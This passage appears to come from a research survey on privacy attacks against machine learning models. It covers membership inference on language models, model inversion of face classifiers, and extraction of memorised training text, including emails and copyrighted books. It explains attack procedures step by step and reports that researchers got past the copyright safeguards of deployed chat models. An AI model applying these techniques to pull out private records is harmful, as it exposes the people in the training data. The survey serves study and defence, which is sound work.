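| arXiv papers | 39.3% | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| PubMed Central | 41.0% | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
| GitHub code | 76.9% | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.683 | 0.559 |

No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except GitHub. Larger models leaked slightly more. On a sample of the whole Pile, the comparison attack's AUC rose from 0.511 at 160 million parameters to 0.558 at 12 billion. Most of the comparison models that Duan and colleagues tried worked poorly. A good comparison model must be trained on similar text but not the same text, and collections gathered from the web tend to overlap.

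Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results. One is that developers train on huge datasets, usually for only about one pass. To test this, the researchers attacked Pythia at successive stages of training, each time using members from the most recent 100 steps. The attack improved sharply in the first few thousand steps, then declined as training continued. In another family of models, whose developers had repeated the training data, the attack's AUC rose steadily with the number of passes.

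The other reason, which has weaker evidence, is that distinct documents share a lot of text, including quotations, stock phrases and boilerplate. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap with the training data, the loss attack's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on PubMed Central. But they acknowledge that this filter creates a distribution shift, because it selects non-members that are unlike the training data. The higher AUC may therefore measure unusual text rather than membership. GitHub also doesn't fit the explanation well, since its non-members had the most overlap but its members were the easiest to identify.

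### Benchmarks split by date

Other papers had reported AUCs of 0.8 or more on pretrained models. Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers had used dates to guess which texts were members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates could have used only the first group.

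Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by keeping Wikipedia members from before March 2020 but taking non-members from articles created in or after August 2023. The comparison attack's AUC against the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Only 13.9% of the newer articles' seven-word sequences appeared in the training data, less than half the share for ordinary non-members.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then tested how well membership can be inferred without querying the model. One of their baselines finds the dates in a text and labels it a member if none is later than a cutoff. Another trains a simple classifier on word counts from 80% of the texts and tests it on the rest. A third looks for words or phrases that occur mostly in members. These blind baselines did better than the best published attack on all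 eight benchmarks in the paper, including the seven below.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (older books and books from 2023 on) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, before and after the Pile | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, before and after the Pile | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
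| arXiv, all earlier papers and March 2023 | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, February and March 2023 | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Narrowing the gap in dates did not remove the problem. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from the template of a conference with a March deadline. The Gutenberg benchmark matched the books' publication years, but the website had changed the format of its preface between the two downloads. Even without the formatting, a blind baseline identified 16.6% of members.

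A blind baseline usually has an advantage over the attack it beats, because it is trained on labelled members and non-members from the same benchmark. The attack may still have detected a leak from the model, but the benchmark cannot separate a leak from a difference between the member and non-member texts. *FiMMIA* (2025) extends the test to benchmarks that combine text with other media, and finds that blind classifiers beat the best known attacks on most of them.

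Das and colleagues recommend testing only on models with a random split between training and held-out data. The Pile provides such a split for Pythia. DataComp-LM, a newer collection, provides training sets drawn at random from a much larger pool of web text, along with models trained on them. Evaluators who use these models must also apply the developers' quality filter to the non-members.

### LiRA with thousands of language models

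Duan and colleagues' results left open whether the low-compute attacks were too crude or the models leaked very little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running the strong attack, which takes much more compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 design, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text.

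For each size, they drew a pool of texts twice as large as the training set and trained every model on a random half, so each text was in the training data of about 64 of the 128 shadow models. Because the halves were random, there was no distribution shift between members and non-members. LiRA used the loss on each text as its score.

Each model in the next table was trained for a single pass over about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which estimates how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data.

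| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same AUC at every size, because they increased the training data in proportion to the model. They offer no firm explanation for why the results were uneven. When they instead trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA worked better against larger models.

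The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, may explain part of the unevenness. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model with a schedule planned for ten passes over the data, and the attack's AUC after the first pass was 0.573. When they trained the same model with a one-pass schedule, the AUC was 0.678. They attribute the gap to the different learning rates at that point in training.

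Repeated training raised the AUC more than any other change.

| Model and data | After 1 pass | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters, 1.1 million texts | 0.628 | 0.744 after 2 passes |
| 140 million parameters, 7 million texts | 0.573 | 0.797 after 10 passes |
| 140 million parameters, 0.5 million texts | 0.604 | 0.944 after 3 passes, near 1 after 13 |

The first row used the same total computation as the single pass over 2.2 million texts that gave an AUC of 0.620. A higher AUC did not always mean more confident identifications, because at the lowest false-positive rates the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

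### Limits of cost and limits of signal

LiRA takes too much compute for an ordinary attacker to run. Attacking the billion-parameter model meant training 128 shadow models on 20.4 billion tokens each, or about 2.6 trillion in total. The same attack on a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need 512 trillion. With only four shadow models, LiRA's AUC against the 140-million-parameter model was 0.594. RMIA, which also compares each text with a sample of other texts, reached 0.643 with the same four.

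More money would not have helped Hayes and colleagues much, however. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The remaining weakness comes from the signal. Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members, 713 were members, although half of the pool was. If only one text in a hundred were a member, the same ratio of correct to false flags would make about one flag in 41 correct. (The texts that LiRA identified correctly were also no easier to extract from the model.)

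Membership was hard to determine for individual texts partly because the attack's outcome depended on chance. Hayes and colleagues attacked 64 models that had each trained on a given text, and the estimated probability that the text was a member typically varied by about 14 percentage points between models. Longer texts, texts with unusual words and texts that came late in training were more vulnerable to attack.

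Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the membership signal in a model built with a full commercial-scale recipe. They repeated the final training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on 4 trillion tokens and then, in that final stage, on another 50 billion. Because the institute had released the random seeds that fix the order of the data, they could repeat the stage exactly, except that they replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own.

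The researchers first matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and how well the model could already predict them. They then added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. They compared the resulting model with the one from the institute's original run, which was trained on neither document. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the added document appeared once in training, after a search of all the training data had ruled out shared passages of 40 words or more.

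One appearance in the training data raised the average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more for members than for their partners, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The member gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real. But attacks without a comparison model barely detected it. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.519, and the best of these attacks had 0.566. The next table shows how much a comparison model helps. In the third column, the attacker can use a separate threshold for each source of text. The fourth column is explained below.

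| Comparison model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 2.8% | 87 |
| The final stage repeated with another seed | 0.745 | 8.2% | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 16.5% | 13 |

No real attacker has the twin, but an attacker who can repeat the published recipe gets most of its benefit. With a single threshold for all sources, even an attack using the twin caught only 3.8% of members. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, fewer than 1% of the documents it flagged would be members. A score that allows for the noise in each document raised the share caught to 8.8%. LiRA, using many models trained with and without each document, might do better, but Banaei and colleagues could not test that with one twin.

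Short question-and-answer posts from StackExchange were an exception. With a threshold set for such posts, the attack detected 52.0% of them, compared with 5.5% of arXiv papers. Training had a similar average effect on both, but the papers' scores varied much more.

Repetition also made individual documents easier to identify here. For arXiv papers, the share identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one appearance to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. Each group with repeated papers had only about 100 pairs, so these rates are rough.

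The effect of inserting a document also faded as training continued. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 training steps kept at most 21% of their initial effect, while those inserted after step 20,000 kept 82%. The final effects were almost equal, at about 0.018, because the learning rate fell to zero during the stage and the early documents had a larger initial effect. Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training were more exposed to membership inference, perhaps because the learning rate in their training runs fell only to a tenth of its peak. Training OLMo to follow instructions afterwards left 89% of the average effect in place.

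### When a near-copy counts as a member

Banaei and colleagues also found that the log-probability of arXiv papers that neither model had trained on rose by 0.0421 per token, because the modified run had trained on so many other arXiv papers. That is nearly twice the extra gain from training on a particular paper (0.0232). An attacker who compared two models without also testing non-members from the same field could easily mistake one effect for the other.

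The boundary between members and non-members is even less clear for two versions of one document. Banaei and colleagues trained on text from the LaTeX source of some papers, then tested text from the PDFs of the same papers. The effect on the PDF text was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX text (confidence interval 10% to 53%). By the standard definition, the PDF text is a non-member, although it contains the same paper.

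*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes two forms of the problem. A text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts in it, and a lightly edited training text may keep its sensitive content without matching the original. For example, a sentence stating that a named person has diabetes is just as sensitive after rewording.

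Duan and colleagues tested the attacks on such edits. They replaced about 5% of the tokens in member texts with others of similar meaning, and set each attack's threshold so that it flagged 10% of ordinary non-members as members. The comparison attack flagged 8.2% of the edited Wikipedia texts and 4.0% of the edited arXiv texts, and the loss attack flagged 2.3% and 2.5%, respectively. Both attacks therefore flagged edited members less often than ordinary non-members.

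Replacing a single token with a random one had a stronger effect, with the loss attack flagging none of the altered texts at the same threshold. This result is hard to explain. A random token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total loss, or less than 0.06 per token in a text of 250 tokens. Per-token loss normally varies much more than that between documents, so some of the altered texts should still have fallen below the threshold.

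The right definition of membership depends on what the test is for. Someone worried about privacy would want to count any version that states the same fact, while a copyright claim may depend on how much of the wording survives. An exact-match test serves neither purpose well. Similarly, differential privacy does not cover paraphrases of a record elsewhere in the data.

### Pooling documents

Weak evidence about single documents can add up, as it does in dataset inference for image encoders. Suppose an attacker has matched pairs, each with one suspected member and one known non-member, and the average difference in score is d standard deviations. The number of pairs needed to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

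$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

For Banaei and colleagues' twin, d was 0.71, which gives 13 pairs. With the published earlier model, d was 0.27, which gives the 87 pairs listed in the table.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, pooled evidence without a comparison model. They split each document into passages short enough for the model and used the low-compute attacks to compute ten scores for each passage. A linear classifier, trained on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, combined the ten scores into one. They then compared the average combined score over a collection with the average over known non-members. The results are for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and collections of 500 documents.

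| Source | AUC for a collection |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.844 |
| HackerNews discussions | 0.709 |
| StackExchange | 0.693 |
| General web pages | 0.550 |
| GitHub code | 0.497 |

For arXiv, the AUC for a single passage was only 0.528. Pooling passages failed where they carried no signal, and the HackerNews figure varied widely between runs. Model size also mattered, since the AUC for arXiv collections was 0.718 with 2.8 billion parameters.

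Puerto and colleagues used the Pile's own split, so members and non-members did not differ in date. But the Pile has too few non-members to fill hundreds of separate collections, so their collections overlapped, which makes the figures less certain. Their single-sentence results of 0.865 for GitHub and 0.931 for web pages are also suspicious, because whole passages from both sources gave results at chance.

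The main danger of pooling is that it magnifies any distribution shift along with the leak. Banaei and colleagues took sets of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on and compared them with non-members from StackExchange. The test wrongly declared the papers members more than 99.9% of the time. A publisher testing a model would therefore need unpublished articles that resemble the published ones in subject, style and date.

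### Attacking the tokenizer

Membership tests on collections of text take less computation when they target a language model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. The vocabulary therefore depends on what was common in the sample. If it contains a whole token for an obscure username, that name probably appeared in the sample many times.

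Building a tokenizer requires only counting, so an attacker could build many shadow tokenizers, with and without a particular collection, and check which group the target's vocabulary resembles. This avoids the heavy computation that makes LiRA impractical, but the signal is still limited. One document can hardly change which pairs are most frequent. A developer may also build the tokenizer from a different sample than the one used to train the model, or reuse an old tokenizer, and then the attack would give the wrong answer about the model. Tests of this attack, like tests of any other, must control for the dates of the text, because recent text uses recent words.

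### Matching generated text

Many commercial models return only text. The attack in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) works under that restriction.

1. Give the model the first half of the document and ask it to continue.
2. Collect 50 or 100 continuations.
3. For each one, measure coverage, the share of the real second half that lies in word sequences which the continuation reproduces, counting only sequences above a minimum length.
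4. Label the document a member if the highest coverage exceeds a threshold.

If the second half has 100 tokens and a continuation reproduces one run of 12 tokens and another of 8, the continuation's coverage is 0.20. The table shows how much the results depended on the source of the non-members.

| Members | Non-members | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known books | Books from 2023 on | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.91 |
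| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Articles from after March 2024 | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia summaries from 2016 | Newer versions of the same summaries | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| The Pile's training set | The Pile's test set | Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.54 |

The first two tests split the texts by date, and the books come from BookMIA, where a blind word-count classifier reached 0.914. A model can also continue a famous novel without having trained on that particular copy, because other people quote the novel. The third test controls for topic but still compares older text with newer text. In the last test, which has no known shift, the attack was only slightly better than guessing.

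Hallinan and colleagues suggest that newer OpenAI models resist membership inference better, but their results are mixed. GPT-4o had a lower AUC than the GPT-3.5 models on the revised summaries (0.55 against 0.58 to 0.64), but a higher one on the articles split at 2024 (0.83 against 0.65 to 0.68). Neither test is clean enough to establish whether newer models are more resistant. The attack does provide a way to compare texts on a service that does not reveal its probabilities, though it needs dozens of queries for each document.

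### Attacks on fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The dataset may hold private emails or medical notes. Its smaller size makes membership easier to infer, as does the usual practice of training on it several times. When Puerto and colleagues trained Pythia further on parts of the Pile's validation set, the AUC for a collection of 500 Wikipedia articles rose to 0.997.

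*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that identifies single passages from the fine-tuning data. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, but only at "error positions", where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong.

A training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If p is 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and if p is 0.10, it is 0.90. Most of the trace of training should therefore lie where the model was doing badly. Let δ be the change in the correct token's log-probability from before fine-tuning to after. The attack adds up the increases and the decreases separately over the error positions E, and takes their ratio:

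$$\mathrm{EZ}(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in E} \max(\delta_t, 0)}{\sum_{t \in E} \max(-\delta_t, 0)}$$

If the changes at four error positions are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the ratio is 10, which suggests a member. If they are 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, the ratio is 0.6. The attacker needs one query to each model and no shadow models.

The next table shows the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate after fine-tuning on XSum, a dataset of news articles. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

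| Model | All parameters trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

On the fully fine-tuned GPT-2, comparing the average loss under the same two models identified only 14.7% of members, so most of the improvement comes from the new score. If one passage in a hundred were a member, just under half of the passages the attack flagged using the new score would be members. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack still identified 33.1% of members, and about three in four flagged passages would be members under the same assumption.

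These results are unlikely to come from a distribution shift. Ilić and colleagues took members and non-members from the same corpora, and the attack on the small LoRA model had an AUC of only 0.553 on XSum. A large difference between the two groups would probably have raised that AUC too.

The comparison between the two training methods is less reliable. Ilić and colleagues used one LoRA configuration and do not report whether the LoRA models learned the task as well as the others. Some of the apparent protection may come from those models having learned less from the articles. LoRA also did not protect every dataset. On AG News, a set of short news items, the attack identified 46.7% of the examples used to train a Llama 2 model with LoRA. A developer who relied on LoRA for privacy would have to test the finished model.

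## Extracting training text from language models, and why classifiers yield less

Membership attacks require the attacker to already have the text, whereas extraction attacks recover it from the model. Language models are far more vulnerable to extraction than classifiers are. The closest equivalent for a classifier is model inversion, which produces an image typical of a class.

### Model inversion on classifiers

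The earliest inversion attack inferred a patient's genetic markers by combining the output of a linear model for personalised medicine with other details about the patient. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the method to other models, including face recognisers. A face recogniser returns a probability for each person in its training data, so an attacker with only a name can search for an image that the model assigns to that name.

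1. Start with a blank or random image.
2. Work out how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of the chosen person.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this probability, and repeat until the model is almost certain.

People could match the recovered faces to names more often than by chance, but *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes the faces as blurry and hardly recognisable. The search doesn't require the result to look like a face, and a deep network can assign high confidence to patterns that don't look like anything.

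Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the search to realistic images. They trained an image generator G on public photographs of other people, together with a second network D that scores how realistic an image looks. The attacker, who needs a full copy of the classifier, then adjusts the generator's input z instead of the pixels, in order to minimise

$$L(z) = -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C(G(z))$$

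Here C is the probability the classifier gives to the chosen person, and λ, set to 100, determines how much this probability matters relative to realism. Against an advanced face recogniser, the new attack improved the accuracy of matching reconstructions to the right person by about 75% over the older attack.

The extra realism does not come from the private photographs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class y is

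$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The classifier supplies only the first factor, so the attacker has to supply the second, which describes what images look like in general. Suppose the generator can make 1,000 pictures of a woman with different hair, clothes and backgrounds, and the classifier assigns her name a probability of 0.99 for each one. These probabilities give the attacker no reason to prefer the picture that was in the classifier's training data, and the hair and clothes in the reconstruction come from photographs of other people.

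The output of a model inversion attack resembles a particular person only when the class is one person. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) defines success as generating realistic and varied samples that accurately describe each class, and tests its attack on faces and chest X-rays. A typical image of one person's face is a privacy leak, but a typical X-ray of a disease shows what the disease looks like without revealing any patient's scan.

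Inversion also does not depend on overfitting. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model is easier to invert the more its predictions depend on the sensitive features. They found that differentially private training gave little protection, which they explained by noting that it is not designed to hide attributes. Their celebrity dataset had about 20 photographs per person on average, which weakens a guarantee that covers one photograph at a time.

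Researchers have also tried to invert text classifiers, but this is harder because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them in small steps as they can change a pixel's brightness. The attacker can adjust the vectors that represent words inside the model, but the results usually fall between words, and replacing them with the nearest words can undo the improvement. Using a language model as the prior keeps the text fluent, but inverting a classifier of film reviews would still produce a typical positive review rather than one a particular person wrote, because the class covers many people's reviews.

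### Why a language model can output a record

A language model assigns a probability to the text itself, and training raises that probability for every document in the training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the ideal solution to the training task would be to memorise which token follows each sequence of preceding tokens in the training set. Real models fall far short of this, but where a model comes close for a particular document, ordinary generation reproduces that document one token at a time.

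Discrete words make inversion harder but extraction easier. A token is recovered correctly if the model ranks it first, even if its probability is well below one. Small errors in the probabilities therefore don't accumulate from one token to the next, and the extracted text can match the training text exactly.

### Planted secrets

Early tests of extraction used secrets that researchers had planted in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a made-up social security number to five megabytes of financial news. They trained a small language model on this text and stopped when its loss on new text was lowest. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

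To compare models, they defined a measure called exposure. The tester plants a random secret in a fixed format, such as a sentence ending in a nine-digit number, and ranks every possible secret in that format by the probability the trained model gives it. If R is the set of possible secrets, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of 29.9. One that ranks thousandth has an exposure of 19.9, and a typical unplanted number has an exposure of about 1. In one experiment, the planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as likely as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

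A high exposure does not guarantee that the model will output the secret. In that experiment, the most likely first digit was 0, but the secret began with 2. An attacker who always chose the most likely digit would have missed the secret, so Carlini and colleagues also developed a search that keeps track of less likely beginnings.

Memorisation depended on both repetition and the size of the dataset. A small translation model fully memorised a secret that was inserted four times. In Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, which was trained on billions of word sequences, a secret inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which places it in roughly the top thousandth of possible secrets. Stopping training early was not a reliable defence, because in a test on a small dataset, exposure peaked just as the model performed best on new text.

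Exposure is useful to a developer who can plant secrets in the training data and retrain the model. An outsider usually does not know whether the data contains a real secret or what format it would have.

### Generating text and ranking it

The attack on GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* removed the need to know what to look for.

1. Generate 200,000 texts of 256 tokens each. Repeat this with two other ways of starting the text, for 600,000 texts in total.
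2. Rank the texts by a score that suggests membership, and remove near-duplicates.
3. Inspect the highest-ranked texts.

Carlini and colleagues selected 1,800 candidates, 100 for each combination of three starting methods and six scores. They searched the web for each one, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. Of the 1,800, 604 were memorised. The table gives the number memorised out of 100 for three of the scores.

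| Score | No prompt | No prompt, more random opening | Short snippet of web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Loss compared with a small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Loss compared with compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Ranking by loss alone mostly found text to which any language model would assign high probability, which the comparisons filter out. The same low-compute membership scores barely beat guessing when Duan and colleagues tested them on ordinary documents from the Pile. They work better here because the attacker can choose the few most extreme cases out of hundreds of thousands. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, so the average gave little sign of what the attack would find.

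Most of the memorised texts were harmless, including news, error logs and software licences. But 46 of the texts, not counting news, named people, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. Some of the memorised strings appeared in only one training document, although a single document can repeat a string many times.

With larger budgets, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from open models such as Pythia (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). They also recovered training text from ChatGPT, after getting past the training that normally keeps it to chatbot-style answers.

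### Prefix tests and (n, p)-discoverable extraction

Generate-and-rank finds whatever a model happens to produce, so it cannot measure how exposed a given document is. The standard test takes a passage of 100 training tokens, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with exactly the remaining 50 (the suffix). Decoding is usually greedy, meaning the model always takes the most likely next token. A real attacker could use the same method, for example to recover the rest of a letter from its first lines.

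Greedy decoding can miss memorised text. In an example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), a Pythia model got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token and did not return to the suffix. When the model sampled each token from the 40 most likely, as many services do, it produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

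Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed a definition that allows several attempts. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts produce the exact suffix at least once with probability p or more. If one attempt succeeds with probability p_z, all n fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so the condition is

$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n \ge p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

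For the passage above, p_z is 0.162. A 90% chance of success requires n ≥ log 0.1 / log 0.838 = 13.03, or 14 attempts. Four attempts are enough for a 50% chance, and 27 for a 99% chance.

The tester can compute p_z without generating any text. One pass of the complete passage through the model gives the probability of each suffix token, and p_z is the product of these probabilities. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in tokens in orders other than left to right.

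The next table shows results for 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. The last column counts every email the model could produce with enough attempts.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Unlimited sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 3.1% | 16.1% |

The last column overstates memorisation, because a model sampled enough times will eventually produce some predictable text by chance. To check how often this happens, Hayes and colleagues ran the smaller model on emails it had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts and p set to 0.9, the rate was 0.3% for the unseen emails and 4.4% for the Enron emails. The unseen emails came from a spam-filtering dataset, so a distribution shift may explain some of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain a fifteenfold difference.

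Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk to a casual user. At p = 0.5, the smaller model needed more than 17 attempts per email before sampling extracted as many emails as greedy decoding did.

### Books in open-weight models

Average rates hide large differences between documents. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization separately for each book. They tested 14 models with publicly downloadable parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and computed p_z at every position. For each of two books, the table gives the share of the text that lies inside a suffix with at least the stated p_z.

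| Model | Book | p_z ≥ 1% | p_z ≥ 10% | p_z ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 (65 billion) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 (65 billion) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
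| Pythia (12 billion) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These are very high probabilities for exact text. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the chance of getting 50 in a row is only 0.5%. Llama 3.1 had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the 200 books. Cooper and colleagues chose half of the books deliberately rather than at random, to include popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

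Prefix tests need half of a book as input, so an attacker can't recover a whole book with them alone. But Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, had it continue from its own output, and recovered an almost perfect copy. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical.

They also checked that the method does not count lucky guesses as extractions. No passage from books published after Llama 3.1's training came near their threshold of 0.1%, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce famous lines quoted in one of them, including Bible verses. Extracting a passage is therefore good evidence that the model trained on those words, but not that it trained on a particular book.

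Exact matching misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. A model produced the exact suffix with a probability of 0.143, and two slightly different versions with probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067. Together, the three give a 36% chance of a recognisable copy in each attempt.

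There are too many possible near-copies to check them all, and estimating their total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The 2026 method instead keeps the 20 or so most likely partial continuations at each token, then adds up the probabilities of the final ones that differ from the original by only a few tokens. This total is a lower bound, because it leaves out near-copies that the search dropped. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

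### Deployed models and ordinary use

Commercial chat models have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when simply asked, but the researchers had to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

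In the best run for each model, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures count only long passages that match the book almost exactly. They can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the settings differed. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The attack still worked on some systems in December 2025, three months after they notified the companies, but it may not work on later models.

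All of these tests were designed to make a model reproduce its training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models copy training data when nobody is trying to make them do so. They used three models with public training data, including OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, and searched the training data for every output. At most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompt was the opening of a training document.

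Without a prompt, the models usually reproduced at least as much training text as when prompted with training prefixes. Most of it was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. Much of what generate-and-rank had found in GPT-2 was similar. A developer who tested only with training prefixes would miss this copying, though it rarely matters for privacy.

### Duplication and model size

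Text that occurs more often in the training data is easier to extract. Hayes and colleagues tested this with phone numbers repeated in the Pile, using the text before each number as the prefix. The extraction rate rose with the number of copies, and so did the amount that greedy decoding missed. Duplication probably also explains much of the difference between books, because popular ones are widely quoted and pirated online. The seven largest models in the 2025 book study all reproduced the same two passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which both contain widely quoted lines.

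Removing duplicates from the training data therefore reduces leaks, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it cannot prevent all of them. A developer may easily find identical web pages but still miss a phone number that appears on a hundred different pages.

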